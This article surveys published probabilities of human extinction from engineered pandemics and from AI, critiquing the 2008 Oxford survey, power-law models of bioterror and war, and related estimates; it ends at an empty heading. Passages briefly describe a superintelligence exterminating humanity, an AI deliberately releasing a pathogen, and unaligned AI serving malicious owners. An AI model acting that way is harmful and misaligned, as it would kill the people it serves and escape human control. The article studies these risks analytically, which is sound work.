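# Published probabilities of engineered-pandemic catastrophe compared with those for AI

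## What the probabilities measure and how they are reached

An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that people have deliberately altered or built, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Since 2008, philosophers, biosecurity researchers and forecasters have published probabilities that such an agent will kill a large part of humanity or all of it, often alongside a probability for artificial intelligence. The best-known estimates for extinction from engineered pathogens this century range from about 0.01% to about 3%, a 300-fold difference.

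Some of that gap is disagreement, and some of it comes from people answering different questions. The 0.01% is the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 among superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 3% is the philosopher Toby Ord's figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and it covers a broader outcome than extinction, over a period ending in 2120. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, puts both in one table and warns that the differing outcomes complicate comparison. Aird (2020), who built a public database of such estimates, records a lower figure of 0.0002% for extinction over the coming century, from James Fodor's critical review of Ord's book.

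### Threshold, period, cause and respondents

The severity threshold is the death toll an event must reach to count. Estimators have set it at 100,000 deaths, a million, a billion, a tenth of the world's population, and all of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that even the phrase "global catastrophe" has no settled meaning. One proposal puts the line at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation puts it at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, 1–5% of everyone alive, so it passes the 10-million line but falls well short of the foundation's.

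Where a source gives no definition, catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means the death of all humans, though the XPT organisers also counted any fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe is a broader term, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (discussed in Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, 2020). It includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can undo.

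Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so anyone who gives existential catastrophe a lower probability than extinction has made a mistake. How much the broader category adds depends on the hazard. An AI system that took permanent control of the world but left people alive would still be an existential catastrophe. A pathogen that left survivors would have to cause a permanent collapse to count as one. The broader definition therefore probably raises an AI estimate more than a pathogen estimate, though how much more is unknown.

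Differences in the period covered are easier to handle. Some estimates run to 2100, some run for a hundred years from publication, and some cover a single year. Simple arithmetic converts one into another, but it relies on a somewhat doubtful assumption, discussed below.

The estimates cover different causes, and their wording does not always make clear which ones. A human-caused epidemic starts with the deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen, engineered or not, so an unmodified virus that escapes from a laboratory is human-caused but not engineered. Estimates for "engineered pandemics" include accidental releases, which estimates for "bioterrorism" leave out. Aird could not tell whether one figure in the database for "global pandemics" covered only natural outbreaks or also the accidental release of an engineered agent.

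AI figures have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. Ord's number is for "unaligned" AI, which could include systems that do not try to follow their operators' wishes, systems that try but make a catastrophic mistake, and systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner. Aird found that Ord's book does not make clear which of these the number includes. The two hazards also overlap. Williams raises the case of an AI that intentionally releases a pathogen, and an estimator could count those deaths under AI, pathogens or both.

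The probabilities depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. Some come from one author, some from a conference audience, and some from panels of superforecasters or domain experts (people recruited for their knowledge of the risk). None of these is a random sample of the people who know most. The XPT organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. When a reader asked about this in the comments under Williams, the organisers replied that their biorisk experts were probably more worried than attendees of an ordinary health-security conference would be.

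Published estimates can also be unrepresentative because some experts won't share their views publicly. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed that this could ever happen. After Manheim took them through what such a disease would need to be like, only one still called it impossible, but they remained unwilling to be quoted because they thought discussing such events at all could damage their reputations. The people who do publish numbers are therefore unusual, and they are also a close-knit group. Aird cautions that many of them had probably seen each other's estimates first, so five similar figures are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

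### From an annual risk to a century

Suppose the chance of some event is *p* in every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, the chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*)², and the chance of getting through *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the event happens at least once in *n* years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A risk of 0.3% a year for 75 years gives a probability of at least one event of 1 − 0.997⁷⁵, or about 20%. Multiplying 0.3% by 75 gives 22.5%, which is the expected number of events (0.225). This is higher than the probability because some futures contain two or more events. The difference hardly matters for small risks but becomes important for larger ones. At 1.5% a year over 75 years, multiplication gives 112.5%, which is impossible as a probability, while the formula gives 68%.

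XPT teams discussing natural pathogens looked at how often epidemics had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, most commonly citing a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Williams reports that several teams extrapolated from this rate to a chance of roughly 20–24% by 2100.

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which most of those forecasters did not believe. Their estimates were below the extrapolated figure, most often because they thought medicine had improved. The assumption is even weaker for engineered pathogens, because both the technology and the defences are changing. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 generalist forecasters, shows how much an annual estimate can change. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%,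 and at 1.5% if large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) acquired certain abilities. If those rates stayed constant for 75 years, the total risk would be 20% and 68% respectively, but nobody in the survey forecast either of those long-run figures.

The two 0.3% estimates are for very different events. One is a natural epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people today, and the other is a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000.

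When the annual risk *p* varies, the total risk is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe. The formula can also convert a total risk into an annual one. At a constant rate, Ord's 1 in 30 over a century corresponds to about 0.034% a year, or about 2.7% over 80 years. The different end dates therefore explain almost none of the factor of 300.

### What a figure rests on

A published probability may be based on opinion, past frequency, a calculation from assumptions, or a mixture of these. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify existential hazards or events close to them, and found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective judgement, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. That group included every source on AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of one of his own estimates, in an interview that Aird quotes,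 "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

A base rate is the frequency of similar past events, which a forecaster uses as a starting point. It is a fairly solid one for natural epidemics, but forecasters still have to choose how far back to look and what to count. For biological weapons, XPT forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempted or merely suspected attacks. According to Williams, most counted only events that would have met the question's own definition, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the weapons questions. They could not use zero as a forecast, because people are plainly able to attempt such attacks.

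No such catastrophe has happened, so some estimates are calculated indirectly. One method is to assume that death tolls follow a particular curve, then use smaller past events to estimate the probability of one far larger than any on record. The curve is often a power law, under which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. Another method is to break the event into steps, such as a laboratory infection and then a failure to contain it, and multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. Readers can check the arithmetic in both cases, which is an advantage, but the results depend heavily on the inputs. Beard and colleagues cite two researchers who estimated how often extreme solar storms recur. After comparing the results, one of them concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly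 likely". Beard and colleagues rate simple models of this sort low for rigour and surveys of opinion medium.

Newer work often combines several kinds of evidence. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, uses historical case studies, expert judgement and base rates in one simple model, so its output depends partly on the historical record and partly on opinion.

No method of estimating the probability of extinction can be tested against past cases. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* states at the outset that past event data cannot quantify the most severe catastrophes, because they have never happened. Their absence from the record is weak reassurance. By the formula above, an event with a 0.4% chance each year will be missing from a century of records about two times in three. In addition, an event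 that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so every surviving observer sees a history without one, however high the risk was. Researchers call this second effect the anthropic shadow.

No one can check estimates of extinction risk against a track record. A weather forecaster can count how often it rained on the days given a 30% chance, but extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to check the forecast. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the extinction risk estimates available at the time used a rigorous method suited to the task. Twelve years later, ÓhÉigeartaigh still described the field as having to "fumble in the dark with what we have".

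### Medians and the AI-to-pathogen ratio

When many people answer, survey organisers usually report the median: line the answers up from lowest to highest and take the middle one. With very small probabilities this choice matters a great deal, because a handful of high answers can drag the mean far above what most respondents think. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019, the mean answer for the chance that no humans would be alive in 2100 was 8% and the median was 1%, according to Aird. There is some evidence that medians are also more accurate. On XPT questions that have since been resolved, taking the median improved on individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

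A median can hide the views of a large minority. If 40% of people thought extinction was certain and the other 60% thought it impossible, the median estimate would be zero.

Medians also behave badly in arithmetic. Take a group's median chance that superintelligent AI arrives and multiply it by the group's median chance that such an AI would then cause extinction. The result can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by that route, as Beard and colleagues warn. Division has the same trouble, and division is the natural way to compare AI with pathogens. The AI-to-pathogen ratio is a source's AI figure divided by its engineered-pathogen figure, for the same threshold and the same period. Here are three invented respondents:

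| Respondent | AI | Engineered pathogen | Own ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 0.67 |
| C | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Median | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |

The group's median for AI is twice its median for pathogens, but none of its three members thinks AI is twice as dangerous, and two think pathogens are the greater danger. Comparing two estimates from a single author, such as Ord, avoids this problem because both reflect one person's judgment.

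The ratio of the two probabilities is still worth computing. Pessimistic panels tend to give high numbers for everything, and dividing one of a panel's figures by another removes some of that pessimism, along with differences of period and threshold between sources. The ratio does not correct for an AI category that is vaguer than the pathogen category, or for comparing a calculated pathogen figure with an AI figure based on opinion. It also compounds errors in the estimates. Ord wrote that each estimate in his book could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3, which Aird thought surprisingly precise for this subject. Two such errors in opposite directions would make the ratio wrong by a factor of 9.

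A high ratio of AI risk to engineered-pandemic risk does not require a high estimate of either. Fodor estimates 0.05% for AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics, a ratio of 250. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the AI figure is for existential catastrophe and the pandemic figure is for extinction.

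## The 2008 Oxford survey

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg informally surveyed the participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These included disasters from engineered pandemics and from superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than any human. Researchers still cite the five-page report of the results, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

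The report does not give the number of respondents, the share of participants who responded, or anyone's profession. Descriptions of the conference give only a rough idea of who the respondents were. The organisers wanted to bring together authors from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays that Bostrom had just edited with Milan Ćirković, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where both editors held positions. The audience was broader. The notes to Oxford University's recordings, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008*, mention both the leading experts whom the institute hosted and the delegates, who got an overview of the main risks. At least one journalist, Ronald Bailey of the magazine Reason, attended, and the institute paid his travel costs.

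One of the roughly twenty talks was on biosecurity and another was on the 1918 influenza. Most of the others covered subjects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, insurance and social collapse. Specialists in biology were therefore probably a small minority of the respondents who estimated the pandemic risks.

### The questions and the medians

For each hazard, respondents estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. These are the medians:

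| Hazard, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
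| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

On these medians, an engineered pandemic is three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but AI is 2.5 times as likely to cause extinction (5% against 2%). Someone could therefore cite this survey to argue that either is the greater danger, depending on the death toll they chose. Other sources show the same pattern.

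The median probability for natural pandemics falls much faster than that for engineered ones as the death toll rises. It is twice as high for a million deaths, half as high for a billion, and one-fortieth as high for extinction. Nuclear war has the same medians as engineered pandemics for a million and a billion deaths, and half the median for extinction.

Respondents were asked about deaths in the single biggest event for pandemics, but about total deaths for AI. Two AI disasters that killed 600 million people each would therefore pass the one-billion threshold, but two engineered pandemics of that size would not. This raises the AI estimates relative to the pandemic ones, though probably only slightly, since few people who expect one disaster on that scale expect two.

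Engineering a pathogen was already possible in 2008, but superintelligence did not exist, so respondents also had to lower their AI estimates to allow for the chance that nobody would build it before 2100. A respondent who saw a 50% chance of superintelligence by then and answered 5% for extinction was implying a 10% risk if it was built. Respondents did not give these two probabilities separately, so a low answer could come from someone who thought superintelligence would be harmless or from someone who thought it was centuries away.

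### From a billion deaths to extinction

Any event that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so dividing the extinction figure by the billion-death figure gives the chance that a catastrophe that kills a billion people goes on to kill everyone. That chance is one in five for an engineered pandemic (2% divided by 10%), one in a hundred for a natural pandemic, and one in ten for nuclear war. For superintelligent AI it is 100% (5% divided by 5%), which means that an AI catastrophe that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone.

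Respondents gave no reasons for their answers, so the cause of this difference is uncertain, but there were arguments for it at the conference. In Reason's *The End of Humanity*, Bailey reports a talk in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that an unfriendly superintelligence would kill off humanity, that people would have nowhere to hide from it, and that they would get only one chance to build a friendly one. Anyone who accepted this argument would expect few AI catastrophes to stop at a billion deaths.

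A disease is different because it has to reach people. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a natural pandemic could cause extinction only if it spread to nearly everyone and either was extremely lethal or left nearly everyone infertile. Participants discussed ways to keep some people out of reach. Sandberg's *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post written a few days after the conference, mentions underground refuges and making sure that nomadic people in remote places stay self-sufficient. Either measure would do more against a pathogen than against an intelligent adversary looking for survivors.

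The one in five and the certainty are only rough estimates, because dividing one median by another has the same flaw here as in the AI-to-pathogen ratio. Both AI medians could be 5% even if most respondents thought a catastrophe with a billion deaths would probably leave survivors.

Sandberg and Bostrom printed the individual answers in an appendix, as grey dots around each median. The dots show how widely people disagreed on each question, but readers can't match a person's answer for a billion deaths to the same person's answer for extinction, so they can't calculate individual ratios. Some people may also have answered one question and skipped the other. Rounding is another problem, because people who guess at small probabilities tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%. Someone whose real views were 6% and 4% could easily have put down 5% for both.

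It is safer to conclude that respondents thought engineered pandemics were much less likely to cause extinction than to kill a billion people, but saw little or no such difference for AI.

### How well the answers fit together

The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, or 16.6% without nuclear war, which the figure for all wars already includes. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. That leaves about one or two percentage points for risks not on the list, of which respondents suggested many, including asteroid impacts, climate disasters, physics experiments and threats nobody has thought of yet. Medians need not add up this way, but the total is at least reasonable.

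Respondents gave molecular nanotechnology weapons (weapons made by machines that assemble products from tiny parts) a 5% chance of causing extinction, but gave all wars together only 4%. Such weapons could kill people outside a war, for example in a terrorist attack, but it is still strange to rate them as more likely to cause extinction than all the century's wars, including those in which armies would use them. Most likely, people did not compare their answers to different questions, or different people skipped different questions.

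The nanotechnology figure also affects how much trust to place in the AI figure, because both are 5% and came from the same people using the same method. Two speakers from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told the conference about desktop factories that could make almost any product, including weapons. According to Bailey's report, this technology would arrive within a couple of decades. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh still listed atomically precise manufacturing, a closely related idea, among technologies that people have theorised about but not developed. Later progress in AI is a good reason to take the AI figure more seriously than the nanotechnology figure, but the respondents did not have that evidence.

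### The authors' warnings

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They first warn that the medians exclude blank answers, although some respondents may have left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero.

Leaving out blank answers could raise the medians a lot. Suppose fourteen people answer a question with 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 14%, and six more leave it blank because they think the event is impossible. The median of the fourteen answers is 7.5%, but counting the blanks as zeros lowers it to 4.5%. The same proportional fall would take the AI extinction figure from 5% to 3%, close to the 2% for an engineered pandemic. Superintelligence probably drew more blanks of this kind than pandemics did, since everyone knows that pandemics happen and many people in 2008 doubted that superintelligence ever would. If so, the reversal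 at extinction is partly a result of leaving out the blanks. The report does not give the number of blanks for each question, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give an outcome more probability when a question spells out the ways it could happen. The form named eight hazards one by one, which may have raised the estimate for each. The bias may have had little effect on the AI-to-pathogen ratio, because the form named both.

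A more serious problem for the ratio is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely if examples or scenarios come to mind easily. These respondents were at a conference full of vivid scenarios. According to Reason, speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause extinction, while speakers on AI and nanotechnology presented theirs as threats that could. The medians follow the same order: 5% each for AI and nanotechnology weapons, 1% for nuclear war and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. Respondents may have learned something true from the talks, or they may have repeated what they had just heard. However, some may have completed the form before the talks on AI and nanotechnology, which came on the last morning.

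Beard and colleagues add that people surveyed at a conference may influence one another, which undermines the main reason for pooling opinions. When many people guess independently, their errors tend to cancel out, but people who have spent three days listening to the same speakers and talking over dinner may share the same errors, in which case surveying more of them would not help much.

Sandberg was aware of the general problem. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* he warns that asking people to estimate likelihoods invites bias and politics, and that people confuse how probable something is with how much it concerns them. Many of the conference participants also attended a workshop on 21 July that reached a similar view. Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) recommends that governments assess such risks with prediction markets, peer review and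 the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The Oxford survey had a single round and collected no reasons, so a reader who disagrees with the 2% or the 5% has no argument to examine.

Respondents gave policymakers more definite advice on biology than on AI. Participants showed a lot of interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and they discussed global rules for the field, or even a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to deal with catastrophic risk. They were split on AI and other emerging technologies. Some wanted to avoid funding the work, while others wanted crash programmes so that the technology would end up in the right hands.

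### Later citations

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, and Beard and colleagues (2020) both quote the survey report's warning about cognitive biases but leave out its sentence about blank answers. Rowe and Beard also observe that surveys of this kind remain "prominent and widely used" despite their obvious shortcomings. Their example is a report for the Global Challenges Foundation that gave the Oxford survey as its only source for the probability of unknown risks. The survey had no question about unknown risks. The closest it came was the gap between the 19% total and the figures for the named hazards, which is a very weak basis for an estimate.

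The economists Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, cite the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics and 5% for AI. They call the survey informal, as its authors did, but leave out the warnings about blank answers and bias. They describe Toby Ord's 3% as slightly higher than the survey's 2%, having noted earlier that his definition is somewhat broader than extinction. They also call AI's 5% the highest probability of all the risks in the survey, although nanotechnology weapons had the same median. The biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already used the 2% in a 2017 cost-effectiveness calculation.

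Aird's database lists both figures with general cautions about estimates of this type, and points readers to the plots of individual answers. Aird also disputes a note in an appendix by Beard and colleagues that the survey gave no time frame, and the survey report's introduction does specify disasters "before 2100". The database's subjective quality weights for estimates of total risk are 10 for the survey's 19%, 3 for the forecasting site Metaculus, and 1 for individual authors, including Ord. Some extra weight for a group is reasonable, but ten times an individual's weight is generous for a group of unknown size.

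ÓhÉigeartaigh cites only the 19%, describing the respondents as "global catastrophic risk experts", and notes that it is similar to Ord's overall estimate of one in six. He adds that both are subjective. The two estimates are also not independent, because the 2008 conference programme lists Ord as co-author, with Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, of a talk on risks with low probabilities and high stakes.

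## Estimates calculated from past attacks, wars and laboratory accidents

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used the Oxford survey's 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic as their first model. They built two more from published data on risky laboratory research, terrorism and war, which gave risks between about 140 and 12,500 times lower than the survey's.

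They needed a probability to work out whether spending money to prevent the very worst biological disasters was good value, and they warn that all three models give only rough orders of magnitude. The models estimate the probability of human extinction, although the laboratory model also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation.

### Pandemics from risky research

Gain-of-function research changes what a pathogen can do, such as how easily it spreads. The US government commissioned a risk assessment of this work from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In 2015, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American laboratories would start a global pandemic.

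Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this, because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied it by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind:

0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 = 0.016% to 0.8% a year

That is the chance of a pandemic. To get from there to extinction or permanent collapse, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would go that far:

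0.016% to 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The first line implies an alarming chance, between 1.6% and 55% over a century, that research causes at least one global pandemic. The second line is reassuring only because of the 1 in 10,000, which is not based on data. Gryphon's scenarios for escaped influenza viruses reached at most 80 million deaths, and the highest toll that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite for a modified pathogen is a billion. They call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" but also excessively conservative, meaning they think the true fraction is probably higher.

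At the top of Gryphon's range, about one research pandemic in 40 would have to end in extinction to match the survey's figure of 2% over a century. At the bottom, the risk would be only 1.6% even if every research pandemic killed everyone. Someone who believes the survey's figure must therefore either accept the upper part of Gryphon's range or think that most of the danger comes from outside this kind of research, such as from weapons programmes.

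### Extrapolating from attacks and wars

The third model uses a power law, under which the share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is

*x*⁻ᵃ

where *a*, the exponent, measures how quickly large attacks become rare. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had put *a* at about 0.5. Each tenfold rise in the death toll then makes an attack about 3.2 times rarer, so one attack in 32 kills at least 1,000 people and one in 71,000 kills at least 5 billion.

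For terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one biological attack a year, and assumed that 10% of attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would lead to extinction as society broke down:

(5 billion)⁻⁰·⁵ × 1 attack a year × 10% = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year

The war calculation draws on 97 wars fought between 1820 and 1997, for which the exponent was 0.41. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. A new war began roughly every two years over that period. They further assumed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in 10% of such extreme wars, and that 10% of those would end in extinction:

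(5 billion)⁻⁰·⁴¹ × 0.5 wars a year × 10% × 10% = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

For risks this small, multiplying by 100 gives the risk per century.

| Model | Risk per year | Risk per century | Survey's 2% divided by this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory research, low end | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00016% | 12,500 |
| Laboratory research, high end | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.008% | 250 |
| Terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.014% | 140 |
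| War | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005% | 400 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their estimates for terrorism and war as the two ends of a range. Because terrorism and war are separate routes to extinction, it makes more sense to add the two probabilities, which gives about a 0.019% chance of extinction per century. Their survey-based estimate is also a range, from 0.05% to 2%, but the lower number is the respondents' median for natural pandemics.

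### What the extrapolation depends on

The terrorism estimate fits the record of biological attacks badly. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Gryphon listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone (five people). Many of the others were hoaxes, threats or failures. With an exponent of 0.5, 42 real attacks should have included about 13 that killed ten or more people and one that killed at least a thousand. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the result roughly fortyfold, to about 0.0003% a century.

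The mismatch may come partly from the data used to estimate the exponent, which covered chemical as well as biological attacks. Deaths and casualties also seem to be somewhat conflated. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is one by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose nerve-gas attacks injured thousands of people but killed about two dozen at most.

Biological warfare fits an exponent of 0.5 better. The historical reviews they used contain 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, including Japanese attacks on Chinese towns that killed or injured 330 people on average and, in one case, started an outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths. From these and the terrorism data they drew up a rough scale: a hundred incidents a century with up to ten deaths each, ten with hundreds of deaths, and one with tens of thousands. On that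 scale, events with a hundred times as many deaths are a tenth as frequent, which gives an exponent of 0.5. That value is therefore not absurd once states are included, although the numbers are heavily rounded and most of the wartime cases happened before the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

The curve then has to be extrapolated a long way, since 5 billion deaths is more than 160,000 times the toll of the worst biological attack in the paper. The war model requires much less extrapolation, because the Second World War killed tens of millions of people and 5 billion is only about a hundred times that. But it also requires a guess about how often biological weapons would cause the deaths.

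When extrapolating this far, a small change in the exponent makes a large difference. If the exponent for wars were 0.5 instead of 0.41, the war estimate would fall by a factor of more than seven, and at 0.8 it would fall by a factor of about 6,000. The two 10% assumptions matter less, since setting both to 100% would raise the war estimate only a hundredfold, to 0.5% a century.

A single exponent may also not hold for events of every size. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to wars under which about 3 in 10,000 would kill 8 billion people, and other researchers used his work to estimate a 1% chance that a war causes extinction over 77 years. Vasco Grilo disputed this estimate in *Can a war cause human extinction?*. Grilo's later *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses annual deaths as a share of world population. In the deadliest tenth of years, conflicts killed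 between 0.175% and 0.63% of humanity, so extinction would require a year about 160 times worse than the worst on record. Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to those years, and the best-fitting ones gave astronomically low chances of extinction, though many curves that are similar within the range of the data diverge beyond it.

One of the people whose estimates Grilo had criticised conceded in the comments that the estimates were probably too high and should have allowed for other models. But the commenter thought Grilo's preferred figure was so small "that something must be going wrong", and questioned the choice to count deaths by year instead of by war.

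The commenter has a good point. Suppose Grilo's curves have a 99% chance of being right and Braumoeller's power law has a 1% chance. The chance that a war kills everyone is then at least 1% of the power law's 3 in 10,000, or 3 in a million, however low the other curves put it. A very low estimate can't be more reliable than the model it came from. But the 1% is a judgement, so the extrapolation again depends on opinion.

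### Why the models are called conservative

Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly argue that when people believe a risk is extremely low, doubt about the estimate should usually raise it, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell also argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the more credible models imply. David Thorstad, another philosopher, calls this argument "the nontrivial probability gambit" and disputes it in *Epistemics (Part 10)*.

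They call the models conservative mainly because historical data leave out technology that makes advanced biological weapons much cheaper and easier to build, which they regard as the primary source of future risk. They chose not to quantify this because doing so would have meant relying on more contentious arguments.

The data also leave out future defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that better vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance could lower the risk by many orders of magnitude, and that their estimates could be wrong by that much. So the models are conservative only if new technology helps attackers more than defenders. That may well be the case, but the attack data can't show it, and some of the inputs are not conservative, such as the assumption that an attack happens every year and always kills someone. Snyder-Beattie evidently doesn't treat the calculations as a best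 guess, having given a figure of 1–3% in 2025, roughly a hundred times the power-law result.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) sums up two objections to the models from the previous instalment of the series. The first is that many of the estimates are orders of magnitude below the 1–3.3% that prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good) give for existential catastrophe from biology by 2100. The second is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support even for these lower estimates.

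The first objection applies to anyone who cites the paper in support of a risk of several per cent, because only its survey gives an estimate close to that. The second, if it succeeds, also means that the calculated figures are not evidence that the risk is low. Thorstad holds that people who propose a high number have to argue for it, and on that view they still have to do so if the calculations fail.

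Thorstad notes that Gryphon's report ran to about a thousand pages without mentioning existential risk. The omission weakens the laboratory model, because the model's first factors come from Gryphon but its last one doesn't. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself, since a study of research accidents had no particular need to model human extinction.

Aum Shinrikyo's motive is also disputed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult sought biological weapons expressly to cause extinction, while Thorstad says the research record makes clear that it had no such aim. Neither power-law formula includes motive, but motive affects whether the curve should continue to 5 billion deaths. An attacker with something to gain from the survivors would want to stop well short of that number, and Aum is the standard example of an attacker who would not want to stop.

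A reader who replied to Thorstad pointed out that the disputed estimates run to 2100, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023. The reader added that no empirical evidence for this could exist yet. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the absence of past attacks as proof of safety. It also means that the case for a high estimate has to rest on a forecast about technology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out.

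Another criticism is about how they used the probabilities. They assumed that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years, so extinction would mean losing 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations ignore background risk, meaning the other threats of extinction that humanity would still face after avoiding one.

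If the risk of extinction stays at 2% every century, humanity can expect to last about 50 more centuries, roughly 1/300 of the 16,000 centuries (1.6 million years) they assumed. At a constant 0.019% a century, it could expect to last about 5,300 centuries, or about a third of the assumed length. The objection therefore weakens the survey version of their calculation most, unless other hazards keep the total risk high. Defenders can answer that the risk may fall after a dangerous period, so a very long future remains possible.

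### Pamlin and Armstrong's placeholders

Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a similar estimate two years before Millett and Snyder-Beattie. In the foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), they gave synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms, a 0.01% chance of "infinite impact", meaning the end of human life or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They gave AI a range of 0–10%.

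They describe their probabilities as rough "placeholder estimates", which they hoped to refine later with expert elicitation, simulations and fault trees (diagrams of the steps needed to cause a failure). They also thought none of the twelve risks was likely to have an infinite impact directly. They saw the danger as a disaster large enough to make social and ecological systems unstable, with the final collapse coming afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly assume that 10% of attacks that kill 5 billion people would lead to extinction.

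The 0.01% falls between their results for war and terrorism, but it does little to confirm them. It was a placeholder, and the 2015 report isn't independent of their work, since Snyder-Beattie is named at the front of it, along with Ord and Sandberg.

The report is consistent with almost any conclusion about how the two hazards compare, because its ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk runs from 0 to 1,000. The wide AI range does at least reflect how little evidence anyone had. A single figure of 5%, the middle of that range, would have looked more informative without being so.

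### Carlsmith's chain of premises

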